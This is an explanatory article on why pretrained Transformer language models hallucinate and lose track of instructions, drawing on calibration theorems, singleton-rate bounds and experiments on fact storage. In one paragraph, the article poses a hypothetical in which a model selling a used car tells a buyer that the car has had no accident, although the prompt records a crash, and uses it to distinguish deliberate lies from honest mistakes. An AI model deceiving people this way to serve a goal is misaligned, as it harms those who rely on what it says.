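# Why Pretrained Transformer Language Models Hallucinate and Lose Track of Goals

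## What pretraining produces, and the two kinds of failure

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, nearly all of which use a neural-network design called the Transformer. In everyday use, these models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts, which researchers call hallucination. They also sometimes produce text that no longer follows the instruction or serves the purpose in the prompt. This second fault has no settled name, so we will call it goal-control failure. Explanations of both faults start with pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which the model only predicts text.

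### Predicting the next token

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all previous tokens. A token is a chunk of text, usually a whole word and sometimes part of one. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, about 30 to 40 percent of which are word fragments. Software replaces each token with an ID number before the model processes it, so the model never directly receives the token's spelling. Barolo says this is why chatbots used to miscount the r's in "strawberry".

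The training text is mostly web pages. Dolma, the corpus behind the first of the openly documented OLMo models, holds three trillion tokens, and by Barolo's figures 85.3 percent of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give more probability to the token that comes next in this text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as maximizing the sum, over every position in a document, of log P(next token | earlier tokens). The negative of this sum is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed.

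Suppose the words "The museum closes on" occur ten times in the training text, seven times before "Monday" and three times before "Tuesday". A model that gives Monday 0.7 and Tuesday 0.3 has an average loss of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. If it instead gives Monday 0.99 and Tuesday 0.01, the average rises to about 1.39, because each of the three Tuesdays now has a loss of 4.6. An even split gives 0.69. The average loss is lowest at 0.7 and 0.3, the frequencies in the text. A model with those probabilities is well calibrated on this phrase, meaning that its probabilities match how often each outcome occurs. The loss depends only on the text, so these numbers would be the same even if the real museum closed on Wednesdays.

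To generate text by sampling, a program draws one token at random from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the example, sampling would produce "Monday" about seven times in ten. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token instead, so it would produce "Monday" every time. With either method, the reader sees the day but not the probability of 0.7 or 0.3 that the model assigned to it.

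### Inside a Transformer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the Transformer in a way that a recent survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still uses. Each token starts as a long list of numbers, called its embedding. This is the starting value of a running total at the token's position, called the residual stream. Each layer updates the total h twice, first by computing h′ = h + Attention(h) and then h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′). After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Whatever one layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, though many components must share the total's limited capacity.

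Attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and from every earlier one. The head converts the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to bring in a mixture of those positions' contents. More weight on one passage therefore means less on the rest. Elhage and colleagues show why this movement matters by considering a model with no layers. It can predict only from the current token, so it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but little beyond such pairs.

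Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and much of the model's factual association seems to be stored in them. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats a stored fact as a mapping from a key to a value. Given a vector for "capital of France", the layer outputs a vector that matches "Paris" better than any competitor. Attention supplies the key, with some noise, so recalling a fact takes both kinds of component. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) presents both the feed-forward account and the competing hypothesis that attention heads matter more for stored knowledge, and cites work that found a small set of fact-related heads in the model Alpaca. The two accounts are compatible if facts have several routes to the output, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that experiments of this sort often find one causal pathway and miss others.

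A transformer uses a fixed number of layers to predict each token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and uses all of them whether it is predicting the token after "two plus two is" or the next token in a hard proof. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 choose among several feed-forward blocks at a layer, but each token still passes through a fixed number of layers. A model can perform more steps of computation only by generating more tokens and taking them as input, as an assistant does when it generates "thinking" before its answer.

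Facts from pretraining are in the model's weights and are available in every conversation, but a goal the user types exists only as tokens in the prompt. It can affect a later word only if attention carries it there.

### Base models and assistants

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. After a question, it may write an answer or more questions, as on a web page of exam papers. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers apply the same log-probability objective to pairs of instructions and good responses, counting only the response tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

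Some developers publish the model at each stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses OLMo 2 7B, which is available as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferences between answers, and after a final round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. A researcher can put the same question to every version to find out whether a fault was there from the beginning, which a failure in the finished assistant cannot show by itself. The boundary between pretraining and post-training has also become less sharp. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), several leading coding models now go through "midtraining" between the two, on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and software-agent records.

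### False statements

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe hallucinations as plausible, confidently stated falsehoods. They asked three popular assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained by saying "I don't know" or asking for context.

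The term also covers statements that the prompt contradicts or fails to support. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the prompt has only one. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the world outside the prompt, as the PGGB answers do. A true sentence can be an intrinsic hallucination. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is historically correct but contradicts the prompt.

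Researchers disagree about which false answers count as hallucinations. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures extrinsic hallucination against the training data instead of the world. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is false by then, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as an extrinsic hallucination. The user still gets a wrong answer, but the distinction helps in looking for causes, because an outdated corpus fully explains the Tokyo answer but not the PGGB example.

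Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that the disagreement over what counts as hallucination can be resolved if evaluators specify the reference world that determines what is true, the part of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination only if the passage takes precedence over real-world facts. On *HalluWorld* (2026), a test built on this scheme, the strongest models were close to perfect on information given to them directly but still unreliable when they had to remember information or simulate what happens next.

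### Output that escapes its goal

A goal-control failure occurs when the goal, instruction or constraint in the prompt does not govern the output, whether or not the output is true. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but it is not the translation the user requested. Some taxonomies also class this as hallucination, under the name "instruction inconsistency". Liu and colleagues treat such errors separately, describing them as correct beliefs with the goal ignored. Their choice seems better because no fact is missing or garbled in the reply, so a theory about missing facts cannot explain the error.

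A summary can have either fault without the other. Liu and colleagues give the example of an article in which a company's revenue of $2.1 billion misses a forecast of $2.3 billion, and a summary in which the company "exceeded" expectations. This summary does the requested task, but its content is wrong. If the user had asked for at most fifty words and received two hundred accurate ones, the constraint would have had no effect. A summary that was too long and also got the revenue wrong would have both faults.

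A wrong birthday is usually a pure hallucination, but one example from the 2025 experiments of Kalai and colleagues is harder to classify. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and in three attempts got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, so all three answers were false, and the answers also broke the instruction to respond only if the date was known. Whether that amounts to a goal-control failure depends on whether anything inside the model represented that the date was missing. The three different dates suggest that the model's probability was spread over much of the calendar, which is some evidence of uncertainty, but not of a mechanism that could use it to withhold an answer.

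The reverse combination is a lie that serves a goal. For example, a model instructed to sell a used car might tell the buyer that the car has never had an accident, even though a repair record in the prompt lists a crash. The statement serves the model's goal but contradicts the prompt. Liu and colleagues mean to reserve the word "hallucination" for a wrong internal picture of the world, but their formal definition covers any output that contains a false claim, so it includes this lie as well as honest mistakes. Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the text, about what the model's internal activations represented while it produced the sentence.

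Output can fail even when it contains no factual claim to check and the model has no instruction to follow. Andreas opens with a story generated by text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. The narrator begins, "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died," and then repeats the sentence. In the rest of the story, grilled cheese was the mother's favorite food, she always made it for the narrator as a child, and after her death the narrator could not bear to eat it. These statements are consistent if the child refused every sandwich and kept refusing after she died. But nobody who wanted to tell that story would open it this way, because the first sentence implies that the narrator did start eating grilled cheese later. Andreas attributes the problem to a failure to model communicative intent, meaning what a speaker aims to convey or bring about. Each sentence is acceptable on its own, but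 together they don't fit any author with coherent beliefs or goals.

Andreas used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain the story. But the story is weak evidence about what pretraining alone produces, because it is a single output, chosen for its oddity, from text-davinci-002, an outdated model that had already been through post-training. Andreas still argues that models sometimes infer an author's beliefs and aims from context.

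These failures have several possible causes. The training text may omit a fact, mention it once or get it wrong, and an objective that matches the frequencies of text has no separate term for truth. The architecture may be too shallow for a computation, or attention may not pick out the relevant passage. Sometimes the weights hold a fact, but a particular wording of the question does not retrieve it. Later training can encourage guessing if graders give a lucky guess more credit than an admission of ignorance. A more radical proposal is that nothing in the model represents a goal. Its apparent purpose would then be a by-product of imitating purposeful writers, and would lapse when the imitation does. These causes can combine. If a birthday appears once in trillions of tokens, the model may learn only a faint association and spread its probability over many dates. An assistant trained on tests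 that give no credit for abstaining then names one of those dates anyway.

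## Why accurate text prediction produces false statements

Removing false text from the training data would eliminate an obvious source of false output, but it would not solve the problem. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a well-calibrated model trained only on true statements will still generate false ones, and gives a lower bound on how often. One of its examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor gives them a fair amount of probability, which is useful when a phone suggests the next word to someone typing. But a program that generates text by sampling from the same predictor will also produce sentences like this that are false.

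A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes none of these errors, and neither does one that only recites error-free training documents, but both predict new text poorly. A model that matched the source of the text exactly would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. Kalai and colleagues therefore studied models that predict well after training on a large but finite amount of clean text. They analyzed these models by relating the task of generating valid statements to the simpler task of recognizing them.

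### From generating statements to recognizing them

A finite set of plausible texts consists of the valid texts, V, and the errors, E. For hallucination, E contains every text with at least one plausible falsehood. The training text comes from a distribution p that gives no probability to errors. Pretraining produces a model p̂, which gives each text x a probability p̂(x). The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E, which is the chance that a text sampled from the model is an error.

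Kalai and colleagues then define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. A coin toss decides whether to draw a valid text from p or an error from E, with every error equally likely. The task is to tell which kind of text came up. Any language model can do this without further training, by the rule "answer *valid* if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and *error* otherwise", where |E| is the number of errors. The threshold 1/|E| is the probability each error would have if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. Write err_iiv for the fraction of cases this rule gets wrong. Then, for any model,

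err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the model's probability p̂(A) and the training distribution's probability p(A), where A is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability greater than 1/|E|. When both terms are small, the model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies texts.

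The proof handles texts above and below the threshold separately. Above the threshold, the misclassified texts are errors to which the model assigns probability greater than 1/|E|. Each appears in the classification problem with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the misclassified texts are the valid ones. If B is the set of all texts below the threshold, twice the misclassification rate on this side equals p(B), because half of the classification cases come from p and p gives errors zero probability. The model's own probability for B differs from p(B) by at most δ. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can go to valid texts, since there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The model must therefore give errors in B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding this to the result for texts above the threshold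 gives the bound.

### A case with 100 birthdays

Suppose every text has the form "[name]'s birthday is [date]", with 100 names and 365 dates. Of the 36,500 possible texts, 100 are valid and 36,400 are errors. Each person comes up equally often, so each valid text has probability 0.01 under p. The model has all 100 names, but its training text gave the birthdays of only 80 people.

A good predictor assigns a probability of 0.01 to each of the 80 birthdays in its training data. It also assigns a total of 0.01 to each of the other 20 people, since new text will mention them too. The training data doesn't favor any date for them, so each date gets 0.01/365, or 1/36,500. This is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the rule labels all 365 dates for each of those people as errors, including the correct one. The 20 correct dates make up a fifth of the valid half of the cases, so err_iiv is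 0.1. The set A consists of the 80 known birthdays, which have a total probability of 0.8 under both p and p̂, so δ is zero. The bound is 0.2 − 100/36,400, or about 0.197. The actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, because a random date has a 1/365 chance of being correct.

This model could make fewer errors by moving probability from the 20 unknown people to the 80 known ones, but it would then predict new text less well:

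| Probability given to the 20 unknown people | Error rate | δ | Average loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0 | 5.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.1 | 5.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | infinite |

The loss in the last row is infinite because the model assigns zero probability to any mention of certain people's birthdays, and a fifth of new text is about those people. Pretraining pushes the model toward the first row.

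### Calibration and the training loss

The quantity δ is a weak measure of calibration because it compares the model's output with real text at only one probability threshold. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing.

Kalai and colleagues show why the cross-entropy loss keeps δ small. They consider multiplying the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is p̂(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change to s in one direction lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Any network flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ. The argument does not depend on the Transformer or on writing one token at a time, because the log-probability of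 a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

There is some direct evidence that base models are calibrated. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. However, the test measured calibration over the letters A to D, whereas the argument depends on calibration over whole statements. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated word by word, yet they produce mostly gibberish. Calibration over facts is also hard to measure in real text, because the same fact can be worded in so many ways.

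### Facts that appear once

In the birthday example, we knew that a fifth of new text would concern people missing from the training data. Nobody can count the facts missing from a real corpus, but a method from Alan Turing, published by I. J. Good in 1953, can estimate how often new text will concern them. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next example will be new is the fraction of examples so far that occurred exactly once, called singletons. If we remove a random example from the sample, it will be missing from the rest only if it was a singleton, so the share of singletons estimates how often a further example will be new.

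Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so that knowing some of them does not help with the others. Training data contains no information about the birthday of a person it leaves out. The proof can therefore treat that birthday as if someone drew it at random after training had finished. Whatever rule the classifier uses for such people, it will then do no better on average than a coin toss, which makes 2·err_iiv roughly equal to the missing share or larger. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

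err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N. The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should make errors on at least about 20 percent of them. With a billion training examples and a δ of zero, the formula gives a lower bound of 18.9 percent. With a million examples, the bound is only 7.7 percent because the allowance for sampling error is larger.

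The 20 percent is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with 800 of the mentions spread over 50 celebrities and the other 200 going to 200 people mentioned once each. The singleton rate is 20 percent, even though 200 of the 250 people, or 80 percent, are singletons. The predicted error rate applies when each person is asked about as often as the corpus mentions them, so most of the questions are about celebrities. On questions about people the corpus never mentions, nearly every guess would be wrong.

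The theorem holds even for a model that gets every singleton right. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that memorizes every birthday it has seen, even once, and guesses only for people it has not seen. Its error rate is still very close to the singleton rate, because the number of singletons indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data. A real network may also fail to retain a fact it saw once, but those errors come from limited storage and add to the statistical effect.

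Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying how often facts were repeated. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 movie records giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data) rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. This is half the increase expected from the singleton rate alone, but it is compatible with the theory because miscalibration also rose.

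Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. They fine-tuned small Transformers on invented biographies and repeated a few of the examples, which made the models overconfident about those people. In T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40 percent, without lowering accuracy on direct questions. The results were weaker in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's assistants. Late repetition increased their false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10 percent. Miscalibration lowers the theorem's minimum error rate, but the actual error rate does not have to fall.

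### Errors that the bound does not explain

The same reduction shows why some kinds of error are rare. A model can learn to tell correct spelling from misspelling, so err_iiv is low and the bound allows a low rate of misspelled output. Country capitals are arbitrary facts, but they appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is close to zero, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get them wrong. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from a rule that also applies to cases the model has never seen. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get such facts wrong.

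Errors on learnable facts may occur because the model is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model completing the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model receives only the words "out of" when it predicts the next word. It must assign the same probabilities to the next word in both sentences, so its error rate is at least one half, no matter how much text it trains on.

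The singleton explanation does not account well for invented references to books and articles, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and indexes list them too, so most references should appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of these hallucinations.

The argument also gives no reason to expect a model to contradict its prompt. Kalai and Vempala note that a system that can check a statement against a source document can filter out contradictions. Much the same is true of many goal-control failures. When a model answers a question instead of translating it into Spanish, the prompt contains the evidence of the mistake, and a model can learn the difference between translating and answering.

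The theorem allows for abstention in the training text, and adding more of it would not remove the problem. Suppose the text answers a question 70 percent of the time and says "I don't know" the other 30 percent. A calibrated model will abstain on that question about 30 percent of the time. That percentage depends on what the writers knew, but to avoid errors, the model must abstain when the fact is missing from its own training. Post-training can teach it to do so, though this makes it less calibrated, and common ways of scoring tests discourage abstention.

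### Producing new statements without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used Kalai and Vempala's original framework to examine whether a model can avoid false statements by giving up calibration altogether. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they call the total of that probability its innovation rate. When the training data is all true, a model can hallucinate only by innovating.

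The converse almost holds. Suppose at most K statements are true, |U| statements are missing from the training data, and each missing statement is as likely to be true as any other. Then each missing statement is true with probability at most K/|U|. So a model that gives some probability to even one of them hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, whether or not it is calibrated.

This result concerns only whether a model hallucinates at all, so a model that produced one false statement in a trillion would satisfy it. If there are at most 1,000 true statements (K) and a million unseen ones (|U|), a model that innovates at all will hallucinate with a probability of at least 99.9 percent. Das and Srivastava bound the rate separately. For any chosen risk of failure η above K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate multiplied by 1 − K/(η|U|), with a probability of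 at least 1 − η. In the same example, setting η to 0.05 gives a factor of 0.98, so a model that innovates in 10 percent of its outputs would, with 95 percent confidence, produce falsehoods in at least 9.8 percent of them.

Under the same assumptions, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grew with the amount of data, so the bound became useless for a large enough corpus. It therefore could not rule out that more data alone would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound has no such term. More data can still help by leaving less for the model to innovate about, but it does not make the remaining innovations true.

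In a test of this idea on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. However, the judges decided only whether each generated text could be a review. The experiment therefore measured how often the models wrote nonsense more than how often they wrote plausible falsehoods, and it is weak evidence about modern assistants.

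The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also rules out inference. A model that has learned to add can infer a true statement it has never seen whenever it adds two numbers that were not paired in its training data. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied a setting with patterns that make such inference possible. As Das and Srivastava describe it, a learner sees only valid strings from an unknown language, gets no feedback on errors, and has to produce new valid strings. The learner cannot in general identify the language, but it can still reach a point where it generates only valid strings.

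Suppose a learner sees the numbers 4, 8 and 16, and knows that the valid set is either the even numbers, the multiples of 4 or the powers of 2. It can safely produce 32, which belongs to all three sets. But if the valid set is the even numbers, a learner that produces only numbers in all three sets will never produce 6. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas (2025) formalized this trade-off between validity and breadth. According to Kalai and colleagues, this line of work shows that for many classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

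Pretraining favors spreading probability over a wide range of texts. The loss is very large when a valid text turns up in training and the model has given it almost no probability. An invalid text never turns up in clean training data, so giving it some probability raises the loss only by leaving less for valid texts.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers make the stronger claim that no language model of any design can avoid hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue for this by diagonalization, a technique Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. They number the models h₀, h₁, h₂ and the possible prompts s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on. They then define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s output, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s output, and so on, so every model is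 wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each prompt must also differ from the outputs of all earlier models in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

The proof is sound, but it relies on an artificial set of correct answers that Xu and colleagues construct specifically to contradict the models. Real facts, such as people's birthdays, are not chosen that way. They also offer more natural cases, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, more than a trillion when n is 40, so any model whose running time grows only polynomially must fail once n is large enough. But they acknowledge that their result does not explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, and recalling a birthday is one of those problems.

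Being wrong on infinitely many prompts also need not mean being wrong often. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from a similar construction that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This does not follow, because a model that failed on every prompt longer than a trillion characters, and on no others, would fail on infinitely many prompts without any user noticing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts when judged against the same fixed set of acceptable answers. Yet its title also distinguishes how many prompts fail from how much those failures matter.

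Kalai and colleagues reply that models can abstain when uncertain. Their example is a simple system with a calculator and a database of answers, which never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to anything else. The diagonal proof applies to this system only because it counts abstention as an error, since it defines the correct answer as something other than the model's output. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but claim that once a model answers questions outside its training data, there is some possible truth under which it is wrong. They add that their theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge, for example from a database.

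*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) tries to counter the objection that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. It uses a paradoxical prompt that asks a model for a grammatical sentence the model can't generate. Any sentence the model produces fails the task because the model has just generated it, and the paper counts a refusal as a failure too. But a refusal contains no false statement, so the example shows that some tasks are impossible without showing that models must state falsehoods.

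A calibrated model may have the information it needs to abstain. In the example with 100 birthdays, the model puts all its probability on one date for a known person, but gives no date more than 1/365 for an unknown person. A program that answered only when one date had more than half the probability would give all 80 known birthdays correctly and abstain on the other 20. Sampling from the same model without that rule produces a false birthday about one time in five.

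## How facts are stored in the weights and what limited memory loses

The calibrated model in the birthday example stored every date from its training data exactly and gave every possible date equal probability for people it had never encountered. Real networks may store a fact only roughly, and they often give confident answers about people who never appeared in the training text. To find out why, researchers train small Transformers on invented facts, so they know exactly which facts each model has seen and how often.

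### From text to weights

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, place of birth, university, major, employer and current city. No attribute gave any clue to another. Each time a person came up in training, a program wrote a new biography by choosing one sentence template per attribute and shuffling the sentences. For each person, the researchers reserved 5 of the 25 templates per attribute for testing, so a model could not succeed by reciting a memorized sentence. The main model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings. A standard run included each of 64,000 people about 32 times.

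The experiment measured knowledge by the loss on the words that state an attribute. A model that has learned only that the 200 universities are equally common gives each a probability of 1/200, so its loss is ln 200, or about 5.3. A loss below that means the model has stored something about individuals.

Training went through three phases. The model first learned general statistics very quickly, such as which universities exist and how common they are. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the level expected of a model that knows nothing about particular people. After this plateau, it began to link particular people to their attributes.

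The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues think this supports a statistical explanation, in which a model needs several biographies of the same person before the text provides enough evidence that the attributes belong to that person. If everyone appears equally often, doubling the number of people doubles the time it takes for each to appear, say, five times.

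During the plateau, the model also learns the attention patterns that recall depends on. In a trained model, early attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token, where they form the key for the feed-forward layers. Later attention carries the relevant attribute to the position where the model outputs it. Until this later attention works, training spreads the correction for a wrong university over many irrelevant words instead of concentrating it on the name.

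An experiment called attention patching tested whether attention causes the delay. The researchers trained a reference model and saved copies of it at several points. They then restarted training from the original weights, but replaced the new model's attention weights with those that a saved copy produced for the same text. The new model had no plateau when the attention came from a copy saved after the reference model's plateau. Attention from early in training, after 500 or 1,000 steps, was worse than an untrained model's, probably because it focused on the words that indicate the type of attribute and neglected the name.

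The two explanations fit together, because a few people who appear often can provide enough repetition for the attention pattern to form, and that pattern then works for everyone. Making some people more common shortened the plateau but slowed learning about the rest. In one run, each of 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as each of the other 120,000 people. By the end, the model was right about the celebrities but only about half the time about the others, who had each appeared about 11 times.

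Large models seem to learn facts in a similarly gradual way. According to Zucchet and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, each encounter with a fact slightly raises the probability the model assigns to it, and the gain fades if the fact does not come up again. A fact that appears once in the training text gets only one such increase.

### Confident answers about strangers

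Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. The best response to a stranger's name is to spread probability evenly over the possible answers, as the model did in the plateau phase, which gives a loss of 5.3 for universities. But as soon as the model began to learn about the people in its training data, its loss on strangers rose above this no-knowledge level because it put too much probability on wrong answers. For example, a model that gives one wrong university a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the others has a loss of about 7.6.

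The training loss does not correct this, because the strangers never appear in the training text. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that storing more names in the same network could make the problem worse, because the keys would lie closer together and a stranger's name would be harder to tell from a familiar one. The model was still less confident about strangers than about the people it had learned, so its probabilities contained some information about which answers to withhold.

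Fine-tuning the model on biographies of new people damaged what it had already stored. Zucchet and colleagues found that its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. The attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that the damage was in the feed-forward layers. A small feed-forward network with no attention showed the same collapse. Further training on people the model had already seen was much safer, and in the celebrity experiment it raised accuracy on the 120,000 less common people from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

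### How much a model can hold

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. Picking one of 200 equally likely universities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even with each parameter rounded to 8 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses a similar test, puts the attributes of one invented person at about 47.6 bits, so 14 billion bits would cover nearly 300 million people.

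This capacity depends on repetition. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. They used random data, which has no patterns to learn, so their figure estimates raw storage.

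By these measures, the model in Zucchet and colleagues' standard run used only a small part of its capacity. The attributes of its 64,000 people come to less than 4 million bits, while 44 million parameters at 2 bits each could store 88 million. The 2-bit figure assumes that facts are repeated more often in training than these were, but the gap is so wide that the model probably became overconfident about people it had never seen long before it reached capacity. Limited memory is a further source of error.

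### Why a small memory accepts falsehoods

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a closed world in which the training data includes every true fact and all other plausible claims are false, so missing training data cannot explain any error. The model only has to distinguish the facts from the other claims, using a limited number of bits.

A Bloom filter, a compact data structure from 1970, checks whether a claim is among a set of stored facts. Suppose a filter has ten positions, all set to 0. Fixed formulas turn the fact "Ada was born on 3 May" into positions 2 and 7, and the filter sets both to 1. Another fact sets positions 4 and 9. To check a claim, the filter computes the claim's positions and accepts it if all of them are 1. Every stored fact passes, but so does a false claim that maps to positions 2 and 9.

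The best possible filter of this kind needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact to accept a share ε of false claims. For a 1 percent share, it needs about 6.6 bits per fact, while an ordinary Bloom filter needs about 9.6. At 6.6 bits each, a million facts would fit in less than a megabyte. But if there are a billion plausible false claims, the filter accepts ten million of them, ten times the number of facts.

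The same 6.6 million bits could instead hold an exact list of half the facts, with no false claims. Guo and Li's theorem explains why training would favor the filter. They score a model by its log loss, which is −ln x when it gives a true claim a score of x, and −ln(1 − x) when it gives a false claim that score. For a fixed amount of memory, when facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible claims, the best policy gives every fact the same score, gives a share q of the false claims that score too, and gives all other claims zero. This takes log₂(1/q) bits per fact, as the filter does, so each additional bit per fact halves the share of false claims accepted.

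If facts and falsehoods have equal total weight in training, a memory that accepts every fact and 1 percent of falsehoods (q = 1 percent) does best by giving the accepted claims a score of 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The average losses on facts and falsehoods then add up to about 0.06. If the memory instead stores an exact list of half the facts, any unlisted claim might be a forgotten fact, so the best score for all unlisted claims is 1/3, and the combined loss is about 0.95. Log loss is therefore much lower when the memory keeps every fact and accepts some falsehoods than when it forgets half the facts. A cutoff on the score can't separate the accepted falsehoods from the facts, because they have the same score.

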